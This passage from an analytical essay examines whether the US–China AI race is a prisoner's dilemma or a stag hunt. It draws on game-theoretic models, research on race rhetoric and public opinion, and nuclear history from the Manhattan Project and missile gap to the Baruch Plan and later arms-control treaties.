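If the rival restrains itself, racing is better when V > pC, meaning that the gain from leading exceeds the expected harm from catastrophe. L doesn't appear in this condition, so fear of losing gives a state no reason to race against a rival that it knows is restraining itself.

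If the rival races, racing is better when (V − L)/2 − qC is more than −L − pC, which simplifies to (V + L)/2 > (q − p)C. The left side is the state's gain from turning certain defeat into an even contest. The right side is the extra expected harm it creates by joining the race.

Suppose V and L are both 10 and C is 100, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing. The results then depend heavily on p and q, and sometimes on L.

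| p | q | L | Racing alone | Restraining while the rival races | Both racing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10% | 10 | 5 | −15 | −10 | Always race |
| 15% | 20% | 10 | −5 | −25 | −20 | Restrain if the rival is at least 50% likely to |
| 15% | 20% | 30 | −5 | −45 | −30 | Restrain if the rival is at least 75% likely to |
| 15% | 30% | 10 | −5 | −25 | −30 | Always restrain |

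With the lowest risks, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get −10, although they could both have had 0.

When p rises to 15 percent and q to 20 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt. Holding back now leaves a state 5 better off than racing if its rival also holds back, and 5 worse off if the rival races, so it makes sense only if the rival is at least 50 percent likely to hold back. If L rises to 30, the loss from holding back while the rival races grows from 5 to 15, and the required likelihood rises to 75 percent. If L stays at 10 but q rises to 30 percent, joining a race adds so much danger that the state does better to hold back even if its rival races.

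### What warnings do to the choice

A warning about the technology favours restraint because, if people believe it, it raises p, q or C. A warning about the rival favours racing because it raises L and may also raise V, as when President Trump wrote that whoever wins AI, wins.

An official who gives both warnings in one speech may therefore achieve nothing. Suppose the states start with risks of 15 and 20 percent, and each needs 50 percent confidence in the other. The speech persuades them that both risks are five points higher, which would reduce the confidence they need to 33 percent. But it also doubles L to 20, which brings the figure back to 50 percent. Both states now think the technology is more dangerous, but they have no more reason to hold back. If the speech also makes each state trust the other less, a race becomes more likely.

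The content of a warning about AI also matters. A warning that AI is dangerous whoever builds it may raise p and q by the same amount, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. A government that is sure its rival will race then has as much reason to race as before, unless the warning also makes it think a catastrophe would be worse. A warning that competition makes developers careless raises q by more than p, so it could persuade even that government to hold back. In this example at least, people who want restraint would do well to explain how racing itself adds to the danger.

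### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence would let the first state to build it overpower every other military. Losing the race would then be terrible, but the same power makes racing frightening too. A state could lose control of the system, a rival might attack the project before it was finished, and even a system that worked as intended could let the few people in charge of it end democracy at home.

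This is a good objection to treating fear of the rival and fear of the machine as separate, but it leaves open how much trust the states would need. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with payoffs of 10 to each state if both cooperate and 1 to each if neither does. If only one defects, it gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. That supports their view that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

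Another of their examples is less encouraging. In this one, the United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that China is 20 percent likely to build one if the United States does not. An American government that cares only about national survival will build a superintelligence unless it is at least 90 percent sure that China will hold back. This example is also a stag hunt, so proving that the race is a stag hunt doesn't prove that the states can avoid racing.

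*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The change happens at a 10 percent probability of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10 percent or more, so they could regard an agreement as feasible in principle. As in the worked example, the loss from being beaten doesn't affect this threshold, but it can raise the trust a state needs to a level that no real government has in its rival.

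The choice to race depends partly on whether a second racer adds danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the expected harm from catastrophe is the same whether one country rushes or both do. In the worked example's terms, q equals p, so a state that expects its rival to race will always race too. Nobody has measured how much danger a second racer adds. If the first superintelligence determines everyone's future, a second project adds danger mainly by making the first one hurry.

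Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a state would stop alone, but only under demanding conditions. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. For two equally capable states in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race, their formulas imply that each would pause alongside the other if it thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To pause while its rival raced, a state would have to think losing control was about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

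They also argue that people increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Most of this concerns scientists, the public or an earlier American administration, so it is weak evidence about the leaders who would have to agree now. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

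### Racing carefully or carelessly

A state that races can still choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model of this choice. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

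Armstrong and colleagues' model also includes "enmity", which is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. It therefore measures a team's fear of its rival relative to its fear of the technology. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A warning that doubled both gaps would leave enmity, and therefore the risk, unchanged. The model excludes enmity above 1, which would describe a team that preferred disaster to its rival's success.

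Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own skill or its rival's, and skill can change a team's score as much as safety can. The model then gives a 50 percent chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and no chance when it is 0.5. With five teams and enmity still at 1, the chance rises to 80 percent. Because the model assumes that some team always builds the AI, fear of the technology can make the builders careful but can't make them stop.

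In the model, if two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent, because a leader with a close competitor takes more risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that the effect can go either way, because states may also discover that they are far apart. Inspections can build trust, but they also reveal capabilities, so they could make a race more dangerous if the agreement later collapsed.

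*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can wait until they understand a technology better. A state that is behind usually waits if it is only moderately hostile or has little chance of winning. If it is very hostile and fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the danger to both sides falls if it catches up. This is a problem for people who hope that denying a rival the technology will allow more time for safety, because export controls that leave a hostile rival slightly behind could be more dangerous than either a very large lead or a tie.

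They also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In the worked example, two states that trust each other both hold back when the risks are 15 and 20 percent, so no catastrophe occurs. If researchers then reduce the risks to 5 and 10 percent, racing becomes the better choice for both, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10 percent. If the states were already racing, the same research would cut that chance from 20 percent to 10. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when states are already holding back out of fear, which does not seem to describe the main AI developers today.

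### When the states disagree about the danger

The most serious simplification in the worked example is that both states hold the same beliefs about the risk. If one government believes the risks are 15 and 20 percent while the other still believes they are 5 and 10, the less worried government will race whatever its rival does. The more worried government can see this, so it races too. Persuading only one government therefore doesn't change the outcome, which is discouraging for campaigners who can mostly reach only their own.

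Governments may also believe that their own scientists are more careful than the rival's. Suppose each state thinks its rival's project has a 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe but its own has only a 5 percent chance. Racing alone now seems to bring a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 5. Racing is still better if the rival races too, assuming the risk is 20 percent when both do. Each state can therefore race while sincerely believing that it is making the world safer. Many Americans think that their companies take more care than Chinese ones, and they may hear a warning about dangerous AI as a warning about Chinese AI.

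Leaders can also be wrong about L. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let a state escape nuclear retaliation. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off computer networks, and the attacker could never properly test its plan beforehand. If he is right, losing the race would be much less dangerous for a nuclear power than Aschenbrenner fears. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to destroy its nuclear weapons might attack first.

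The example also treats the states as equally strong. Roussel and colleagues find that when one is ahead, the leader may pause for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races on because it sees a chance to overtake. States can also race on some kinds of AI and not others. Two states could hold back from superintelligence and still compete hard to put ordinary AI into their factories. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that scholars mostly avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses.

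Finally, real governments can change course. Abraham and colleagues show that countries can sustain restraint over many rounds if each threatens to race permanently once the other does. For this to work, countries must benefit more from steady development than from a mutual rush in the period before the decisive breakthrough. It works best when that breakthrough is probably far away. If leaders think superintelligence will arrive within a year, they may fear it more, but the threat of future punishment will do little to deter a rival from cheating.

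## Whether race language creates a race or reports one

American alarm about China's AI has grown since 2017, and so have American efforts to stay ahead of China. The alarm may have caused the competition, or officials may have been describing a competition that already existed. Or better AI may have caused both, by giving governments more to fear and more to compete for. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead us to expect different things.

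| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Alarm causes competition | People who hear race messages become more willing to race, and governments race even against rivals who are far behind |
| Competition causes alarm | Alarm rises when a rival speeds up and falls when evidence shows that the rival is slow |
| New capabilities cause both | Alarm and competition both jump after technical breakthroughs |

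The order of events gives limited evidence on whether race language creates a race or reports one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. So the alarm was partly a response to a real Chinese ambition. The Biden administration introduced its broad export controls on chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so public excitement about chatbots can't explain them. But researchers and policymakers had been watching AI improve quickly since at least 2020, which may have influenced the controls.

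Alarm about a rival can easily be mistaken for the cause of a policy that came before it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. The alarm over R1 spread only afterwards. 80,000 Hours recounts that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment and that the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day. Calls for deregulation followed.

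### What coding documents can show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells made the most detailed count of American security language about AI, using twenty-five texts. They searched government department websites for documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and added statements by scientists and think tanks, Aschenbrenner's essay, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They tried to include texts that didn't fit their hypothesis.

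They then labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization". They took the initial codes from securitization theory and added others after a first round of analysis. They applied "risk" 1,135 times across all the texts, "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times, so talk of enemies was much less common than talk of risk.

Their sharpest contrast, between the military language of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the regulatory language of Biden's 2023 executive order, is hard to interpret. "Militarization" made up 43.7 percent of all codings in a report by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares neutral briefings for Congress. That is four times the commission's 10.67 percent. The report was about AI and national security, so the figure probably reflects its subject more than any wish to militarize AI. The commission's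 military language may also partly reflect its subject.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the commission's interim report of November 2019, so the report and the order also come from different presidencies, and the report came out before ChatGPT and the order after it. They note that most threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and most risk-based ones from Biden's, but they consider this evidence inconclusive. They don't report whether a second person, coding the texts independently, would have chosen the same labels.

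This research is limited as evidence of causation mainly because it didn't measure what happened after anyone spoke. The commission called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and the Biden administration imposed them the next year. The people behind the controls included Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, according to a *WIRED* report cited by Transformer. The commission's report may have led to the policy, but if the same people wanted the controls all along, it may have been only an early sign of it.

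*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, a study of 44 documents from 2019 to 2025, concludes that AI's future will depend less on technical capabilities than on political choices informed by how people talk about AI. This may be true, but nobody can establish it by analysing documents alone.

### Does race language change people's minds?

Experiments are better at showing causes because researchers randomly assign who hears which message. Few experiments have tested race, national-security or extinction messages about AI, and the closest one is old. In *Artificial intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. A chapter of their report, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes how they tested arguments about an arms race.

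All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning, but appealed to the good of all people.

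Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

The official's appeal and Hawking's warning made little difference. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, though GovAI doesn't explain what this percentage measures. That result may be due to chance. With three articles and two statements, the researchers made six comparisons, so even if none of the articles worked, there was about a one-in-four chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold. The result fits the idea that people become more willing to hold back when they learn that racing is dangerous, but Hawking's warning was similar and didn't have the same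 effect.

Even the people who read no article had been told that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested only what a further argument adds to race language, and the small effect of the official's appeal does not show that race language is harmless. A better experiment would include a group that heard nothing about a race and another that heard that AI might escape human control.

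Participants on average weakly agreed with both building up military AI and cooperating with China, and their answers on the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many evidently saw no conflict between them. A government could probably find public support for either policy.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed messages about AI's environmental effects to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies, so framing can change what people want from AI policy, at least for a short time. In the conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries, including the United States and China, chose between invented policies whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety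 to innovation and international rules to national ones. The experiment did not test whether talk of a race would change these preferences.

Opinion polls suggest that many Americans don't accept the race argument against regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead. People can hold this preference and still want the lead, which Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent of Americans consider extremely or very important.

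Everyone in these polls answered much the same question, so the results can't show whether mentioning China changed the answers. The polls are also weak evidence about officials, who decided on the export controls without a public vote. An official who reads intelligence reports and fears blame for a defeat may react to race language very differently from a voter answering a survey.

### The race against a German bomb

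Historical cases provide another kind of test. If a government races because it fears a rival, it should slow down when it learns that the rival is behind or has stopped.

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within a year refugee physicists were warning the American government that Hitler might get an atomic bomb. Their fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and a military uranium project. But in 1942 the German army decided a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war and gave up control of the project, though German scientists continued small-scale reactor research. The United States began the Manhattan Project that same year.

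In November 1944 the Allied intelligence mission Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because of the German threat, left Los Alamos at the end of the year. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July.

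Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but the project could continue without it. This is only partial evidence that races outlive their causes, because the United States was still at war with Japan. By then it had also built huge plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, and some officials were thinking about the bomb's value against the Soviet Union. A government that starts an AI programme to beat one rival could also find other uses for it.

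The Manhattan Project also shows that states can race without any public race language. The warnings reached a small official audience, and the work was secret. The secrecy itself drew attention in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. His letter was probably not decisive, since Soviet spies had already reported on the British work. Still, a government that speaks calmly about AI while hiding its research might not reassure anyone.

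### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies knew little about how many missiles the Soviets were building. In August 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

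John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of photographs from spy flights, but he couldn't publish them without revealing the flights. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that it had only 10 to 25 missile launchers. The real number was about four, and the United States had many more.

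By then Kennedy was president and had sped up American missile production. He continued the build-up after learning that the gap favoured the United States, which eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. One explanation is that the alarm had created budgets, promises and military plans that were hard to undo. Another is that the United States would have built a large force anyway, since the missiles were useful and the Soviet Union would eventually build more too. Eisenhower had approved the Minuteman programme before Kennedy took office, so the false alarm more plausibly affected the speed and size of the build-up than whether it happened.

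The missile gap is also the clearer example of a prophecy that helped fulfil itself. Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles, and the buildup that followed gave the United States a large lead. Many historians think this imbalance was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union then built a very large missile force of its own.

DeepSeek's model, like Sputnik, was a real achievement from which people drew exaggerated conclusions. But Soviet missiles were hidden, while anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models, so mistakes about China's AI should be easier to correct.

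### Alarm that doesn't follow the evidence

Pew Research Center found in 2026 that Americans were three times as likely to name China as the United States when asked which was more advanced in AI, although many weren't sure. Tests of the models show China about six months behind. Americans already rated China higher in Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey, in which 52 percent considered China's AI research above average or best in the world and 46 percent said the same of American research.

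Officials and advisers know more than the public, but their fears may not follow the evidence closely either. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, several people in Washington told the researcher Zilan Qian that the United States should get further ahead first. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that when she asked how far ahead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

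She thinks the fear survives because people keep finding new grounds for it. If Chinese models are behind, people point to China's electricity, data or engineers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into much AI without advanced chips. It has trained many good researchers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

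This is good evidence that the alarm is more than a report of China's progress, but it doesn't show that the alarm is irrational. A six-month lead could disappear quickly, and people who think losing would be a disaster may reasonably worry about even a small chance of it. But if no amount of evidence would reassure them, we can't learn much from their alarm about what China is doing.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

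China competes hard in AI, but in the American race story it is also trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of this in what China says or does in public. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than during the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied race rhetoric for years and concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

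The behaviour of Chinese companies mostly supports this view. 80,000 Hours points out that most of them publish their best models for anyone to use. A government that expected superintelligence to decide who dominates the world would probably not let its companies give away their progress. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Qian reports that DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. If the Chinese government had started a crash programme, it would probably have spent more on such companies.

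However, China may be holding back from pursuing superintelligence because it lacks chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress both to constraints on the industry and to the government's priorities. If the constraints matter more, China might turn to superintelligence once it has enough computing power, and its present behaviour would be weak evidence of what it wants.

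The best evidence that China is racing comes from Chinese companies' own statements. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Chinese lab leaders speak openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better versions of itself. Many people expect superintelligence to arrive this way. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence, though he expects this could change quickly.

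Chinese and American companies set their own goals, which are not government policy. If Zhipu's plans proved that China is racing, OpenAI's plans would also prove that the United States is. Yet the American government has not always acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under some conditions.

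Beijing doesn't seem to be racing to superintelligence yet, though some Chinese companies are working on methods that could lead to it. A secret government programme is possible, but there is little public evidence of one. Aschenbrenner could accept all this, since he was forecasting an enormous Chinese effort.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) gives a different reason to expect such an effort. Chinese leaders also hear American warnings that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else. If they believe these warnings, they have reason to do whatever it takes to catch up or to stop American development, perhaps by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Americans would then see China's response as proof that they had been right.

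In her examples, China mostly responds to American actions rather than words. After the United States restricted chip sales, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. The fund was China's third round of state-led investment in chips in a decade, so the American restrictions can't be the only reason for it. They may have made it larger or more urgent.

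If China does begin a crash programme, Aschenbrenner's supporters could say that he predicted it and his critics that he helped cause it. The timing might help settle this. A Chinese effort that followed a breakthrough in AI would support his forecast, while one that followed new American restrictions or an American crash programme would support Werner. If a breakthrough and one of these American actions came within the same few months, only records of what Chinese leaders said to each other might show which mattered more.

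## Nuclear weapons from failed international control to partial limits

The Manhattan Project outlasted the German threat that had prompted it. By September 1945 the United States had defeated its enemies, no other country had an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union was still officially an ally. Many scientists and some officials thought the bomb itself was now the main danger. Conditions were therefore good for testing whether a warning on behalf of humankind could persuade a great power to hold back.

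### From Bohr's warning to official policy

Warnings about nuclear weapons began before anyone had tested one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his concerns to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August. Bohr wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that Stalin would have less reason to see their secrecy as a threat. In September the two leaders treated his warning about a shared danger as a matter of national security. They agreed to keep the secret and to look into Bohr's activities, in case he was leaking information to the Russians.

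After Hiroshima, the idea of international control spread quickly. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for "international action" to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025). In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission. International control, which would normally have seemed naive, was becoming official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe add, however, that support for such schemes can be "tenuous and cynical".

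### Inspection, punishment and who disarms first

In January 1946 the American government set up a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The committee asked a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how international control could work. The main difficulty was that a country can use the same uranium, and much of the same equipment, for electricity and for bombs. If countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to work out what each country intended to do with them.

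Oppenheimer's group proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any government that ran such a plant itself would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and perhaps a year's warning.

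The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version of the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". The speech is a very clear case of humanity securitization by an official of the strongest state.

But Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that Baruch had added a demand for "condign punishments" for violators, which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape. Delegates privately called this unrealistic. Acheson also opposed it, because he thought a great power that broke the agreement would hardly submit to punishment because of a voting rule, and that the demand would make Soviet acceptance even less likely. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points out that the United States could count on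 a majority of the votes, so the Soviet Union would have had no protection without its veto.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, offered a different plan. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the details of international control would come later. Only the United States had bombs, so it alone would have given up weapons at the start.

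Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to act first. It would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium and inspect its industry, and to stop its own bomb project, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Even after the United States destroyed its bombs, its engineers would have known how to make more. Whichever side went first would have been vulnerable if the other had cheated or changed its mind.

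Neither government was willing to take that risk. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the making of the bomb, the American government thought Soviet troops threatened eastern Europe and knew that its own army was shrinking fast. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

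The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and in August Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. On 31 December the UN commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan was never carried out.

This fits Sears's view that national securitization defeated humanity securitization between 1942 and 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, expected very different things from an agreement, and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. If they are right, better language would probably not have saved the plan, and the case can't show that the language of national security made it fail. It does show that an official appeal on behalf of humankind, made by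 the only country with the weapon, was not enough for the plan to succeed.

### How governments came to depend on the bomb

The United States had nine bombs in 1946, about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 by 1960. There was at least one more chance to stop part of this build-up. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, government scientists led by Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested that countries promise not to develop it. They thought outsiders could probably detect a test, so the promise might not need inspectors.

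Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build one too. Nobody had offered Moscow a mutual limit, so it is impossible to know whether it would have accepted. Fear of the rival led directly to racing, even though this limit would have been easier to check than the one Baruch had proposed.

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*), Rendall treats the early disagreement about the bomb and the later dependence on it as an example of the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology is easiest to control before people agree that it is dangerous. Western governments relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the larger Soviet army, and laboratories, military careers and alliances grew around them.

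Dependence is the more convincing part of this account. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney finds that radical proposals to remake world politics dominated the nuclear debate from 1945 to about 1960, before the great powers had large arsenals and before anyone understood the ecological effects of nuclear war. So there was plenty of alarm at the start. Rendall could reply that there was still no consensus and that the doubters included the two leaders who mattered most. But even if Truman had been fully persuaded, he would still have had to decide whether to trust Stalin.

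The weapons have lasted for reasons besides dependence. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because it leaves much of the risk to later generations. His newer article adds survey evidence that many Americans and Russians have thought a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most did not name it as one of their country's biggest problems. They seem to have seen it as a distant worry or as something they could do nothing about. Politicians with four-year terms have much the same reason to leave the problem to someone else.

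Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer a deeper explanation for this postponement, based on the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They argue that sovereign states depend on the assumption that political life will go on indefinitely, so a warning that humanity might end implicitly challenges the whole system of states. In their view, policymakers therefore "eternalize" the threat, or treat it as permanent. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) had earlier warned that this way of thinking hides how serious the nuclear threat is and makes war more likely.

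The theory is hard to test because officials seldom state the assumptions it describes, and ordinary fear of the other side explains most of what happened in 1946 without it. The theory describes the next forty years well. The superpowers eventually signed treaties on the assumption that nuclear weapons would continue to exist. Diplomats who no longer expected to abolish the bomb could bargain over where to test it and how many missiles to build, so "eternalizing" the threat may even have helped them agree on partial limits.

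### What had changed before each treaty

These limits came after most of the American build-up and in the middle of the Soviet one. The table gives approximate stockpiles in the year of each agreement. The American figures up to 1987 come from declassified government records, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates. The 2026 figures are expert estimates reported in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

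| Year | Event | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 | Baruch Plan fails | 9 | 0 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I | 27,000 | 14,000 |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 2026 | New START expires | 4,000 | 4,000 |

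In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the crisis left both Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to negotiate. Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was also turning up in milk, and the public was afraid of it. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, agreeing to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

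They could check this from a distance, because such tests were fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. Kennedy wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev offered three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. Both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Kennedy also had a traditional national security motive, since he hoped the ban would make it harder for China to get the bomb.

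China tested a nuclear weapon anyway in 1964, four years after France. Washington and Moscow now had a common interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. The United States eased that fear by giving up its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would have served. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian plants. The five that already had them promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. For the superpowers, the treaty was closer to denying others the bomb than to restraining each other, although most of the countries they denied it to agreed to go without it.

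By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. A freeze ten years earlier, when the United States was far ahead, would have locked the Soviet Union into inferiority. Satellites had also solved part of the inspection problem. Each side could photograph the other's missile silos without sending inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a state is sure it can strike back after an attack, more nuclear weapons bring it little benefit. That made a limit easier to accept.

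The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also required a change of belief. If one country can shoot down incoming missiles, its rival has a reason to build more of them, so defences can drive an arms race. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained this to Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967. Kosygin replied that defences save lives. Five years later, Soviet leaders agreed to limit each side to 200 interceptors. They may have come to accept McNamara's argument, but they also had a more practical reason to agree. The US Senate had approved an American system in 1969, and the Soviet Union might have struggled to match it.

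SALT I, signed the same day, froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 land-based ones for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and the number aimed at each side kept rising.

The 1987 treaty was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed new missiles that could reach all of western Europe, and in 1983 NATO began deploying American ones in reply. Advocates of negotiating from strength can point out that the American missiles gave Moscow something to bargain for. But the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the first ones arrived, and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, later made the deal.

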